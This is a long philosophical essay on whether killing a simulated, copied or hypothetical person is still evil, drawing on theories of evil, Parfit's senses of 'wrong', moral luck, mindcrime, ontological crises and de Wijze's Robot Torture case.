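# Whether killing a simulated person is still evil once the victim proves to be only a model or a hypothetical

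## The case and the terms it needs

The killing of simulated people is a topic in moral philosophy that also draws on the philosophy of mind, the criminal law of attempts and the psychology of moral judgement. One narrow question is whether an apparent murder was still evil if the victim later turns out to have been only a model of a person, or to have existed only in a hypothetical that a computer worked through or somebody merely described. No single text founded the discussion, and much of the relevant writing is about other subjects, such as bombs that fail to go off.

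In an invented case, Mara lives in a world she takes to be real, and she kills a man there called Tom out of malice. She is not defending herself, nobody has forced her, and she understands what he will lose by dying. The case has four versions, which differ in what kind of thing Tom later turns out to have been.

- (a) The copy version. Tom was an approximate copy of someone: a simulated mind that resembled a particular person and differed from that person in some respects. The original may still be alive.
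- (b) The prediction version. Somebody wanted to know what Mara would do if she met Tom in certain circumstances, and ran a simulation to find out. The whole scene belonged to that run, Mara included. The circumstances themselves may never arise.
- (c) The hypothetical version. Somebody described the scene or reasoned about it, but nothing ever computed a mental state of Mara's or of Tom's.
- (d) The survival version. Tom died, and people believed that he lived on elsewhere, perhaps as a running copy of his mind. That survival proves to have been only a model or a supposition.

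### Models, simulations and hypotheticals

A model stands in for something else and keeps only some of its features. A street map is a model of a town, and a household budget is a model of next month's finances. Neither does anything by itself, whereas a simulation is a model that changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) narrowly defines a simulation as a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. To simulate a severe storm, meteorologists treat the air as a continuous fluid, divide the space it fills into a grid, and have a computer update the grid's values at short intervals. A simulation of Tom would step through the states of a brain and its surroundings in the same way.

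Scientists use simulations mainly for prediction, as when weather forecasters simulate storms that never arrive. The prediction version of the case has the same purpose, but it simulates a person. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, takes its title from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for moral harm that occurs within an AI's own thinking. Such harm could arise because the best predictive model of a human being may be detailed enough to be a person. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* calls hypotheses of this sort that are themselves people "model citizens".

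Most models of people are far simpler than that. In the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 segregation model, the "agents" are squares of two colours on a chessboard, each with a coded preference about the colour of its neighbours, and moving a square wrongs nobody. Many cases lie between a coloured square and a brain simulated cell by cell, and the phrase "only a model" does not specify where Tom falls among them.

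A copy is a model that resembles one particular original. A recipe copied with two quantities wrong is still a recipe, but philosophers of science disagree on whether a simulation that misrepresents its target is still a simulation. Paul Humphreys's definition requires the underlying model to represent its target correctly, while a more recent one by Alvarado requires only that somebody designed or hypothesised it to mimic the target. The looser definition suits Tom better. If his makers gave him the wrong temper or childhood, he is a poor likeness, but he might still be able to suffer. According to Arbital, moral harm depends on whether the model is a person, not on whether it is the same person as its subject.

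Unrun hypotheticals are the most common kind. Anyone who thinks "suppose I had missed the train" has made one. So has every psychologist who asks volunteers about the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. The volunteers judge whether switching the train is right, and no one thinks anybody has died. The line between running a scenario and merely having one can still be hard to draw. In Aguirre's *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, a vengeful djinn replaces a full simulation of a suffering man with ever neater mathematical equivalents, until the djinn has only uncomputed formulas and cannot tell where the suffering went.

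### Who can be a victim

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong or harm. Kicking a neighbour's fence or dog may wrong the neighbour, but the harm to the dog is itself a further reason not to kick it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines moral status similarly: an entity has it if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake.

Many philosophers add a highest grade, full moral status, which they ordinarily grant to adult human beings. It brings a very strong presumption against killing. That presumption bears on Mara's motive, because it rules out counting the pleasure someone would take in killing such a being as even a weak reason to kill.

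Even if what Mara did was wrong, it doesn't follow that Tom had moral status. Kant, for example, argued against cruelty to animals because it may breed cruelty to people, which is a reason to spare the animal for people's sake rather than its own. Someone could likewise condemn the killing because of what it does to Mara, or to the people she will meet next, while holding that Tom, like the fence, was not a moral patient.

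### Bad, wrong, evil and blameworthy

People who disagree about Mara may be answering different questions. They may be asking whether the outcome was bad, whether the act was wrong, whether it was evil, or whether Mara is to blame, and these questions can have different answers.

An outcome can be bad without anyone having done wrong. Malle (2021), reviewing the psychological research in *Moral Judgments*, gives the example that breaking one's own leg is bad, while breaking someone else's is morally wrong. On his account, judgements of wrongness apply to intentional acts that violate a moral norm, and they take the agent's reasons into account. Blame applies to a person, who can be blamed even for an accident if they could and should have prevented it. In philosophy, Zimmerman (2006) draws a related distinction in *Moral Luck* between judgements of virtue and vice, judgements of obligation,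 and judgements of responsibility.

The word "wrong" needs to be divided into further senses, because Mara did not know what Tom was. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed several. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* illustrates them with a man who takes a baby's candy and throws it in the dirt for his own amusement. He does not know that the candy is poisoned and that he has saved the child's life. His act is wrong in the belief-relative sense, since it would be wrong if his beliefs were true, but not in the fact-relative sense. Whether it is wrong in the evidence-relative sense depends on what the available evidence gave him decisive reason to believe. The essay raises doubts about giving one word so many senses. It considers using a single sense with a qualification, "wrong, given only what he believed", but concludes that the qualification cannot be made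 intelligible and finds no better replacement.

Mara believed that she was killing a man, so her act was wrong relative to her beliefs. If nothing in her world indicated otherwise, it was also wrong relative to her evidence. Whether it was wrong relative to the facts depends at least partly on what Tom is. Much of the dispute about her is over whether "evil" depends on the facts or on her beliefs.

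The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) distinguishes two senses of "evil". In the broad sense anything bad is evil, including a toothache or a harmless lie. In the narrow sense, which is the one at issue in Mara's case, the word covers only the morally worst acts, characters and events, and only moral agents can do evil. Paul Formosa's *A Conception of Evil* notes that breaking a promise may be wrong without being evil, while the Holocaust was both. Philosophers disagree about how evil differs from ordinary wrongdoing. Luke Russell holds that an evil act is simply a very wrong one, while Todd Calder argues in *Is evil just very wrong?* (2013) that the two differ in kind. On either view, a person can deny that Mara's act was evil and still call it wrong, even gravely wrong.

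A person can be blameless for harm they caused, or blameworthy when they caused none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows a case from Oscar Wilde, in which a man on a country estate fires into some bushes and hits someone hiding there. If he had no reason to suspect that anyone was there, he is not responsible for the terrible outcome. Mara may be in the opposite position, since she was sure that she had a victim but there may have been none.

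In experiments that Malle reviews, psychologists varied separately whether an agent meant harm and whether harm followed. People judged an accident less severely than a failed attempt, and a failed attempt less severely than a harm that the agent both intended and caused. The outcome also affected judgments of blame more than judgments of wrongness. The ranking suggests that if Tom turns out to have been nobody, people will judge Mara's act less severely than a completed killing but much more severely than an accident. This finding describes how people judge, and they may judge badly. They also don't always distinguish between kinds of moral judgment. One study in the review found nearly the same ratings whether people were asked if an act was wrong, forbidden or blameworthy.

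### The two arguments

The argument that the act is still evil has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Whether an act was evil depends on what the agent did, to whom, and in what state of mind.
2. Either Tom was a being that Mara could harm, or her intention is enough for evil.
3. The discovery alters neither of these facts.
4. So the act is still evil.

A defender needs only one half of premise 2 to be true. On the first half, if Tom was a moral patient with a life to lose, Mara maliciously killed a victim, and calling him a model does not excuse her. The second half requires no victim and depends only on what Mara meant to do. It has support from theorists who hold that trying to set off a bomb in a room full of innocent people is evil even when the police stop it. Premise 3 assumes that a finding about Tom adds to what people know without changing Tom or Mara's malice. The word "alters"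 can mislead here, because a discovery can show that everyone was mistaken about a fact without changing the fact.

The opposing argument makes use of that possibility. Its steps carry on the numbering.

5. An act is evil only if it has a victim, someone who suffers significant harm through it.
6. The discovery shows that Mara's act had no victim.
7. So the act was never evil.

Most theorists of evil accept something close to premise 5, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The conclusion uses "never" rather than "no longer", so its defenders need not claim that the killing was evil on the day and stopped being evil when the news came. Both sides can agree that the news did not change the past act, and still disagree about whether the act was ever evil. Those who accept the conclusion can also still think badly of Mara. Some philosophers who refuse to call a failed attempt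 an evil act take it as a sign of an evil character, and they could say the same of what she did. They could add that she acted wrongly given what she believed, and deserves blame.

### Where each version applies pressure

The copy version doesn't change Mara's intention, but it raises the question of whether she could harm Tom, which is the first half of premise 2. The same question affects premise 6, because learning that Tom was a copy does not by itself establish that there was no victim. It must also be shown that this copy was not a moral patient, which leads into the dispute over whether a simulated brain can be conscious. Premise 1 has a smaller difficulty, because if Mara's grudge was against the original, "to whom" has two possible answers.

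In the prediction version, both halves of premise 2 are in doubt, because Mara was also part of the run. Tom was harmed only if the computation contained someone in his place, and there was malice only if it contained someone in Mara's. It could have contained one without the other. A forecaster who cares only about what Mara would do might model her closely and make Tom little more detailed than one of Schelling's squares.

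An unrun hypothetical causes problems for the argument from premise 1. Nobody did anything to anybody, in any state of mind, and "Mara takes her world to be real" is only a sentence in a description. People can still judge the act described, as volunteers do in every trolley study, and Malle notes that people typically judge what is permissible or forbidden before anyone has acted. But they are judging that the act would be evil, while the conclusion at step 4 is about an act that took place.

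Premise 3 is harder to defend in the survival version. In the copy and prediction versions, the facts about what Tom was were already fixed when Mara killed him. In the survival version, how much he lost may depend on whether something elsewhere continues his life, and that something might start running only after his death. Mara's beliefs matter too, because if she also believed Tom would live on, she may have intended something less than the end of him. The discovery now counts against the opposing argument, because it removes Tom's supposed survival and so leaves a victim where some people had thought there was hardly one.

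## Whether a later discovery can change what an act was

Asking whether Mara's act remains evil assumes that it was evil to begin with and suggests that an act can stop being evil. The opposing argument concludes that Mara's act was never evil. Suppose a shopkeeper accepts a banknote in the morning and a bank clerk finds in the afternoon that it is counterfeit. The note was already counterfeit when the shopkeeper accepted it, so the clerk's finding only corrects a belief about it. If the central bank withdraws a genuine note at midnight, however, the note's status does change, because it stops being legal tender.

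On most views of evil, the discovery about Tom is like the clerk's finding, since Mara's malice and Tom's nature were both fixed by the time he died. The discovery could end the act's evil only if that evil consisted partly in what people later know or think. Mara could then make her act less evil by forging records that showed Tom to be an empty model and getting everyone to believe them.

Later events are harder to dismiss than later discoveries. In three cases from the philosophical literature, a later event seems to settle what an earlier act was, whether it was justified, or whether it could have wronged anyone.

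### A shooting that becomes a killing

A shoots B in a duel at dawn, and B dies of the wound at dusk. Judith Jarvis Thomson asked when A killed B. "At dawn" suggests that B died then, while "at dusk" suggests that A did something then, though A may himself have been dead since the morning. Bennett (1973), in *Shooting, Killing, and Dying*, answers that A performed one action, which was a shooting at dawn and became a killing at dusk. Thomson had dismissed this description as "merely fanciful".

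Bennett argues that an action can later acquire characteristics it did not have when it occurred. A man can similarly become notorious after his death, because notoriety depends on other people. Wagner's mother gave birth to the composer of *Parsifal* in 1813, but that description did not fit the birth until he composed the opera decades later. Similarly, prosecutors may charge A with assaulting B and change the charge to homicide after B dies.

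An opponent can reply that the shot was the cause of B's death all along and that people just had to wait to find out. Even if Bennett is right, his account does not apply to Mara's act. On his account, B's death, which the shot caused, turns the shooting into a killing. The discovery adds no such effect, because whatever happened to Tom was over before anyone learned what he was. The discovery could make the killing famous, and Bennett does count fame among the characteristics an action can acquire late. But just as fame doesn't make an insult more insulting, it would not make Mara's act less evil.

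The survival version is less clear. If a copy of Tom starts running after his death, that is a new event, so Bennett's account at least allows that it could affect what the killing was.

### A choice that only success can justify

In his essay *Moral Luck*, Bernard Williams imagined a painter called Gauguin who leaves his family for Tahiti, though he cannot know whether he will become a great artist. Williams held that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself". Because success comes years later, it seems the choice cannot be justified until then.

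Critics object that whether a decision is reasonable depends on what the person could know when making it. On this view, good results may vindicate a reasonable gamble but cannot make a foolish one reasonable. Williams also held that an injury on the voyage that stopped Gauguin from painting would not make his choice unjustified, but that failing because he lacked the gift would. If Gauguin lacked the gift in Tahiti, he presumably lacked it when he left home, so this second kind of failure looks much like a discovery about what was already true.

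Williams's argument doesn't help Mara much in any case. He was asking whether Gauguin's choice was rational given his interests, not whether his family had a complaint. Mara's project was to kill a man. If Tom was a person, she succeeded, but that doesn't justify the murder. If he was an empty model, her project failed, and she has nothing like Gauguin's paintings to weigh against what she did. Whether luck in the result of an attempt should reduce blame is a separate dispute.

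### A moral status that depends on the future

The closest thing to an exception concerns the victim's moral status. In *Creation Ethics*, Harman (1999) defends the Actual Future Principle, which holds that an early fetus that will become a person already has some moral status, while one that will die as an early fetus has none. By "early fetus" she means one with no intrinsic property, such as conscious experience, that would by itself confer moral status. She uses the principle to explain how a couple can rightly love a fetus they plan to raise, even though an early abortion needs no moral justification.

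Suppose the couple then suffer a miscarriage. Their love would have been fitting if the fetus had been the beginning of their child, as they believed. According to Harman, it turns out that the fetus never had moral status. She rejects a rival principle, on which the fetus has status whenever the woman intends to continue the pregnancy, because a woman who kept changing her mind would switch the status on and off. On Harman's own principle, the fetus's future determines whether it has status, and the answer is the same throughout its early existence.

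So even here nothing loses the status it had. Harman also bases the fetus's status on its own later life, not on what anyone finds out about it. By the time of the discovery Tom's life is over, and either he had experiences or he never did. Her principle would be more relevant to a stored copy of Tom that nobody had yet run. By analogy, deleting the file would wrong nobody, whereas damaging a file that someone was going to run might harm the resulting person. This stretches a principle about living organisms, though Harman (2024), in *Loving Someone Whose Death Wouldn't Matter*, describes the principle as a limited version of a broader "Ever Conscious View".

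Chambers instead proposes that a fetus can come to have moral claims on people who have taken up the activity of creating a person. Such a claim can begin partway through, but it begins because people take up an activity, and learning what Tom was is not an activity of that kind.

In one of Harman's examples, a pregnant woman smokes because she is planning an abortion, then finds that she cannot get one. It turns out that she has harmed a being with moral status, but Harman holds her blameless because, given what she knew, her smoking should not have harmed any such being. The man who fired into the bushes likewise did harm without blame. Mara's case is close to the reverse, since she may deserve blame without having harmed anyone.

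### Wrong relative to what

Derek Parfit's three senses of "wrong", relative to the facts, to the evidence and to the agent's beliefs, allow a more exact comparison. In an early draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) used a simpler pair, objective and subjective rightness, with subjective rightness depending on what the agent has reason to believe. If someone has every reason to think an act will save a life and it kills instead, the act is subjectively right and objectively wrong. He added that objective wrongness doesn't imply blame. Utilitarians can say that Hitler's parents acted objectively wrongly in having a child, since this means only that the act would have been wrong if they had known the consequences.

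Frank Jackson devised a medical example that shows how far the senses can diverge. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* recounts a version in which Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug B is a partial cure. Of drugs A and C, one is a complete cure and the other is poison, but Jill can't tell which. Suppose that a complete cure is worth 100, a partial cure 40, no change 0 and death −1,000, and that on her evidence A and C are equally likely to be the complete cure.

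| Jill's option | If A is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give A | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| Give B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Give C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In fact A is the cure. Relative to the facts, Jill ought to give A, and giving B is wrong because it leaves John 60 points worse off than A would. Relative to her evidence, she ought to give B, since A and C each carry an even chance of killing him. Suppose Jill carelessly convinces herself that C is the cure. Relative to her beliefs, she ought to give C, although her evidence counts heavily against it and it will kill John.

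Philosophers disagree about which of these answers gives her real obligation. Zimmerman (2006), in *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?*, rejects both actual value and perceived value as the standard and defends a refined version of expected value. Smith, in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, sets out the main argument against the actual-value standard. The argument is that a conscientious doctor would give B even though she knows one of the other drugs would be better, and since a conscientious person does not deliberately do what she believes is wrong, giving B cannot be wrong. Bykvist (2018), in *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman's Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, rejects the premise about conscientiousness, arguing that a conscientious person who is uncertain about morality itself may rationally choose an option that is guaranteed to be wrong.

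Mara faced no dilemma like Jill's. Her act stays wrong relative to her beliefs and her evidence after the discovery, because the relevant beliefs and evidence are those she had when she killed Tom. Her evidence that Tom was a person need not have been conclusive. If it had given a nine-in-ten chance that he was an empty model, there would still have been a one-in-ten chance of killing a person. On the scale used for John, that is an expected loss of 100, offset only by her own satisfaction. Harman recommends similar caution to a pregnant woman who has not decided about abortion, and says that she must not smoke.

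Only the fact-relative answer depends on what Tom was. If he was a copy who could suffer and lose his life, the killing was wrong in that sense both before and after the discovery. If he had no mental states at all, it was never wrong as the killing of a person. People who condemned it on that ground had good reason to, but they were mistaken about what he was, and the discovery corrects that mistake.

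The answer to one question about an act does change with later discoveries. The Philosophers' Magazine lists, among the ways to ask about an act, whether it would be wrong "given what we know (even if she doesn't)". If the people investigating Tom's death ask this on Monday, the answer is yes. If they learn on Friday that Tom was an empty model, the answer may be no, because they know more, though the act is the same. Someone who says on Friday that the killing is no longer evil may mean only that the answer to this question has changed.

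### When the discovery unsettles the word "person"

All this assumes that people know what they mean when they ask whether Tom was a person, but some discoveries make the question itself unclear. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes what happens when an agent replaces its ontology, or model of what the world contains, but its goal is still defined in the old terms. A machine might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may no longer be able to tell what counts as success.

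As a remedy, De Blanc proposes looking for a mapping between the two models that lets each predict the other as accurately as possible. Each state in the new model then takes its value from the corresponding old state or mixture of old states. He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, then learns it has five. The best mapping his program found matched the old ends to the new ends and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. The right-hand end kept all its value, as intuition suggests it should.

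That result depended on where the goal was. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the new middle cell would have been given about half the value. An approximate copy of a person may be like that middle cell, since it corresponds partly to what people used to call a person and partly to what they called a model. Few people would accept "half a murder" as a verdict on Mara, and de Blanc himself calls his method ad hoc.

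Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, argues that people face the same difficulty. In everyday thinking they divide the world into themselves, other people and "dumb matter", and they treat pain as if it were a label attached to a person, though physics contains no such labels. He suggests that people get by because they keep this picture and consult physics only where they need it, but he doubts that this would still work in a world where many people had a "zillion copies" of themselves. He also questions whether any principled translation of human values must exist.

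Dai doubts that losing faith in God is a severe crisis of this kind, because the new picture of the world is the old one without any gods. The change is similarly mild if Tom alone turns out to have had no mental states. The town had one person fewer than its inhabitants thought, and "murder" still means what it always did. But if they learn that everyone in the town, including themselves, is a computation, they have to decide whether "murder" still applies to anything.

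In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He thinks they should conclude that warmth is made of moving particles and go on valuing it, rather than conclude that nothing is really warm. In his view, "there is really no such thing as heat" sounds like physics but is a recommendation to stop caring about warmth. "There was no Tom, only a computation" can likewise sound factual while recommending that we not care about Tom. It may mean that nobody felt anything, which would be a fact about Tom, or it may assume that a person made of computation doesn't count, which needs an argument. A reader's comment on Dai's essay makes a similar point with a joke about a killer who pleads that he cannot have killed anyone because nothing really exists, and is told to tell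 it to the nonexistent prison walls.

Arguments on Arbital can also support revising the word. If people had valued the "heat" of fireplaces and of chili peppers as one thing, learning that the two differ physically might lead them to value them differently. "Murder" may likewise combine several things: a malicious choice, the end of a conscious life and a loss to the victim's friends. These occur together in ordinary cases, but in Tom's case some may be present without the others. Revision is also reasonable where a moral theory grew out of a factual mistake. People who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid made warmth good, should go back to their feelings about warmth instead of looking for the next best fluid. Likewise, someone who condemned murder only because it releases an immaterial soul should go back to whatever first made killing seem terrible. Yudkowsky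 sees a risk in going back too far, since Christian beliefs about souls helped produce opposition to slavery, and someone who rejects those beliefs would still want to keep the opposition.

He also concedes that a being that no longer cared about warmth at all would be consistent, so his argument can only appeal to people who still care. As a test, he asks them what they would think if they had grown up knowing the truth. People who had always known that they and their neighbours were computations would presumably still have a word for murder, and would use it for what Mara did to Tom. If they had also known that a few figures in the town had no mental states, they would probably have a different word for destroying one.

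## Whether an evil act needs a harmed victim

Suppose Tom was one of the town's figures who had no mental states. Then Mara took no one's life, and nobody felt what she did to him. Under premise 5 of the opposing argument, an evil act must have a victim who suffers significant harm. If that premise is true, her act was not evil. A few philosophers reject it, and one of them has devised an example in which the victim is a machine.

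### Definitions that require serious harm

The philosopher Claudia Card defines evils as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A harm is intolerable if it makes life not worth living from the point of view of the person living it. Card deliberately leaves out motives because she wants her theory to focus on victims' suffering.

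For John Kekes, an evil action combines a malevolent motive with serious and excessive harm, and has no morally acceptable excuse. Todd Calder requires that the victim suffer significant harm and that the agent want this harm for the sake of an unworthy goal, meaning one whose achievement would not make up for the harm.

Paul Formosa's definition in *A Conception of Evil* also considers both the harm to the victim and the wrongdoer's culpability. The wrongdoer must be at least partly responsible for others suffering a harm that would normally wreck or end a life. He must also deserve our strongest condemnation once we have weighed his intention, motive, circumstances and so on.

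Formosa defends this combination with examples. Dave, who hardly ever drinks, hears that his closest friend has died, gets drunk, drives home and causes a crash that kills a family of five. He is overcome with remorse the next day. Dave is to blame for immense harm, yet many people would hesitate to call what he did evil, so blame and harm together are not enough. Malice is not enough either, since someone can mildly insult a bus driver out of malice without doing evil, an example Formosa takes from Luke Russell.

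In the bus driver example, the passenger intends and causes only trivial harm, so the example cannot show whether the insult falls short of evil because of the harm intended or the harm caused. It therefore doesn't settle Mara's case, because Mara intended the gravest harm there is. To show that actual harm matters, Formosa would need a case in which someone intends a terrible harm and none follows.

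Formosa's definition does not cover Mara's act if Tom had no mental states, even though it includes the word "normally" and killing a man does normally end a life. Formosa chose the word with a different case in mind, in which a torturer does the same thing to a hundred people, one of whom is so resilient that the torture does not wreck his life. Formosa holds that all hundred acts are evil because the torturer could foresee what such treatment normally does. But the resilient man was a real victim of torture, and the definition still requires an individual who could suffer. Formosa may since have relaxed this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists a 2019 paper of his both among the accounts that require harm and among those that count some failed attempts as evil.

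### Definitions that require a connection to harm

The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer holds that an evil act must be connected to severe harm but need not cause it. In an interview with Marshall, *law and ethics*, he defined evil conduct as arising from "sadistic malice or heartlessness or extreme recklessness that is connected to severe harm", with no significant extenuating circumstances. Planning a massacre but leaving the killing to others has this connection, for example, as do some failed attempts.

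Russell's definition, quoted in Crofts's (2022) review of Russell's book *Being Evil*, has a similar structure. Under this definition, an action is evil if it is "a wrong that is extremely harmful for at least one individual victim" and the wrongdoer is fully culpable for that harm. An action is also evil if it is "appropriately connected" to such an extreme harm, "actual or possible", and the agent is fully culpable for the action.

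Russell had explained "appropriately connected" in an earlier book, in a passage that Stephen de Wijze (2017) quotes in *Small-Scale Evil*. An action has the right connection to an extreme harm in any of these circumstances:

- the agent culpably produces the harm or intends to produce it;
- the action would foreseeably have produced the harm if it had succeeded or had its typical effects;
- the action is an appreciation of the harm, as when someone savours the sight of it.

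Mara plainly intended an extreme harm. Whether that harm was possible with nobody to suffer it remains open, and the answer depends on how one treats attempts that could never have succeeded.

The last item on the list covers the sadistic voyeur. Suppose Alex comes across Carol in extreme suffering and watches with delight. He did not cause her suffering and does not add to it, and she never learns that he was there. Kramer calls Alex's conduct evil, though of a low grade, because it is connected to the severe harm that someone else did to Carol. He adds that Alex also harms her by reducing her to a plaything, and that a voyeur can harm even the dead in this way.

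De Wijze agrees with Kramer that the voyeur does evil but disagrees about why. He thinks the evil lies in Alex's gloating, and that Carol's suffering is a background condition that makes Alex's pleasure possible, much like her being nearby. The comparison is weak because Alex delights in her suffering, not her location. Still, the two explanations diverge if Carol was only acting, because Alex would have gloated just the same but the severe harm to which Kramer connects his conduct would never have occurred.

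Kramer and de Wijze disagree in the same way about an example from Eve Garrard, in which a tyrannical state kills a boy and charges his parents for the bullet. Kramer thinks the charge is evil because of its link to the boy's death. If the bullet had missed, he says, charging for it would have been wrongful but not wicked. De Wijze thinks the charge would still have been evil on a small scale, because the state would be exploiting the parents' love for their child to show off its power over them.

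### When the motive is enough

Garrard's own theory is about how an evildoer deliberates. Anyone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond has a reason to wade in that is weighty enough to cancel, or in Garrard's term "silence", the reason to keep their clothes clean. An evildoer silences the wrong reason, so she gives weight to her clothes and none to the child's danger. Critics reply that this theory clears too many people of evil. A man who feels a slight pull to save the child, but lets it drown to keep his trousers clean, has not silenced the reason to save it, yet what he does still seems evil.

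Adam Morton thinks an evil act results from a learned way of getting around the inhibitions that stop most people from even considering certain ways of hurting or humiliating others. In *Bad versus Evil*, a draft for a seminar on genocide, he argues that such motives can appear in very minor acts. A schoolchild sees a drawing pin on an unpopular teacher's chair, says nothing, and watches with delight as she sits on it. Morton would call this slightly evil. By contrast, the manager of a famine relief project who drinks all night, and whose mistakes then cause people to starve, has done something far more wrong than the schoolchild without being evil.

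Morton admits that people don't ordinarily call such pranks evil, and compares this with their not calling the sun a star. The comparison may hide a change in what "evil" means. Formosa, in *Evils, Wrongs and Dignity*, warns that philosophers talk past each other when they have different concepts of evil in mind. His own concept covers only acts so morally grave that they go beyond ordinary wrongs. The drawing-pin prank is far less serious than that, and if Morton is describing a family resemblance among malicious acts, he and Formosa may not be disagreeing. De Wijze's position is harder to reconcile with Formosa's, because he holds that small-scale evil is significantly worse than ordinary immorality and that we are right to be horrified by it.

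### Robot Torture

Kramer challenged defenders of small-scale evil to produce a persuasive example of a wicked act without very serious harm. In one of de Wijze's two answers, an undertaker named Fred follows a dead man's secret wish by cooking parts of the body into a stew for the funeral guests. The guests never find out, and Fred revels in having tricked them. Kramer can still object that Fred violated the dignity of the mourners, who are real people.

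The other answer, Robot Torture, involves no such people. In a secret dungeon, Bert tortures and kills Sam, a robot that he knows has no feelings or consciousness, out of extreme malice and sadism. Sam screams, bleeds and dies just as a human being would. De Wijze also rules out harm to anyone else. Bert owns the robot, so he damages nobody else's property. Nobody sees or hears about what he does, so he sets no bad example. He doesn't violate the rights of anyone living or dead. He enjoys himself enormously, but only because he is pretending that Sam is a real and defenceless person. He would torture a real person if he were not afraid of getting caught.

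De Wijze calls this evil because Bert has the motives and perverse pleasure that, in de Wijze's view, mark a torturer's act as evil. He thinks the motive makes an act evil, and harm is an "intensifier" that determines how large the evil is. Since Bert harms nobody, his is a small-scale evil. De Wijze thinks large-scale evils always merit severe punishment, while a small-scale evil might merit none, however badly we think of the person.

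De Wijze considers two answers that Kramer could give. One is that Bert's pretence is itself a connection to severe harm. De Wijze says this connection would be very loose, and an actor who pretends to smother Desdemona on stage would have it too. The other, which de Wijze thinks Kramer is more likely to choose, is that Bert does nothing evil. De Wijze replies that this goes against strong intuitions. He could also appeal to Kramer's own observation that evil acts provoke a shuddering horror, whereas other wrongs provoke indignation. Many readers will feel something like horror at Bert, although a lifelike scream may be enough to produce it.

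Formosa separates hard intuitions, which nearly everyone has and would refuse to give up for any theory, from weak ones, which people would drop if the theory were otherwise good. He thinks that a weak intuition cannot refute a theory by itself. His example is a case of Geoffrey Scarre's, in which somebody knocks away an elderly disabled man's crutches and causes only shock and a few bruises. A theorist who requires serious harm can point out that such an attack would normally cause it. He can also add realistic details, such as a bored teenager showing off to his friends and a sturdy old man who grumbles and walks on, and the act stops looking evil. If neither reply works, he can accept that the act is not evil, however awkward that seems, because his theory handles other cases well.

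Appealing to an act's normal effects won't help with Bert, since damaging a robot does not normally wreck anyone's life. Adding details to the case helps more. In a footnote, at Garrard's suggestion, de Wijze describes a Bert who would never hurt a human being. This Bert has the proper inhibitions, may think that what he does to the robot is evil, and struggles against the urge but gives in. De Wijze suggests that his conduct might still be evil. Yet this Bert looks more like a man with a shameful compulsion than like someone who does the worst things people can do. If so, much of the horror at the original Bert comes from knowing that he would do the same to a person if he dared, which would be true even if he had never bought a robot.

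### Evil acts and evil people

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two compatible replies to the Robot Torture case. The first is that Bert's act is harmless and therefore not evil. The second is that Bert may be an evil person even though he has not performed an evil act, which would explain the feeling that something evil is going on.

This reply requires an account of evil people that doesn't depend on what they have done. Some philosophers define an evil person as one who often does evil acts, but Bert may never have done any. Others require only a disposition to do them. The original Bert has that disposition, because only fear holds him back, whereas the struggling Bert probably lacks it. Calder instead defines an evil person as one who regularly wants other people to suffer significant harm for the sake of unworthy goals. That would include a sadist who is too cowardly or incompetent ever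 to hurt anyone.

De Wijze also describes a sadist who sits alone and imagines atrocities for pleasure, with no robot or victim. He classes this as small-scale evil too. Daniel Haybron invented a similar character, who wants everyone to suffer as much as possible but is paralysed and unable to communicate. Formosa calls her vile but not evil. He says that many people have cruel fantasies at their meanest moments, and that she might not act on hers if she had the chance.

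The solitary sadist is a problem for de Wijze because de Wijze's reason for condemning Bert applies equally to the sadist. If gloating over imagined torture is enough for evil, a person can do evil while sitting still. Some people will accept that, but the word "evil" would then cover daydreams as well as massacres, which is hard to reconcile with its narrow sense.

A theorist who denies that Mara's act was evil may want to call her an evil person instead, but she believed she was killing only one man. Formosa defines an evil person as someone unreformed who repeatedly commits evil acts or at least intends to. Calder requires a regular tendency, so Mara meets neither definition unless her malice towards Tom was part of a pattern. Someone who follows Formosa's early paper would then have to conclude that she did nothing evil and is not evil, although she deliberately did what she believed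 was murder.

### What Bert did wrong

Most philosophers hold that an evil act must at least be wrong, though Calder doubts even that. De Wijze deliberately removes everyone whom Bert could have wronged, so his argument needs another reason to call Bert's act wrong. Tillson offers one in *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?*, where he argues that simulating a wrong is always *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a moral reason against it that other reasons may outweigh. He uses "simulating" to mean choosing a character's actions through an interactive system such as a video game, so reading about a murder does not count. His claim is not about the player's motives or whether games make people violent.

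Tillson starts from Morgan Luck's puzzle, the gamer's dilemma. Many people think it is permissible to murder a character in a game but not to molest a child character, even though neither act harms a real person. Tillson sees no relevant difference between the two and rejects the judgement that virtual murder is permissible. He suggests that people may be comfortable with it because they grew up around simulated violence.

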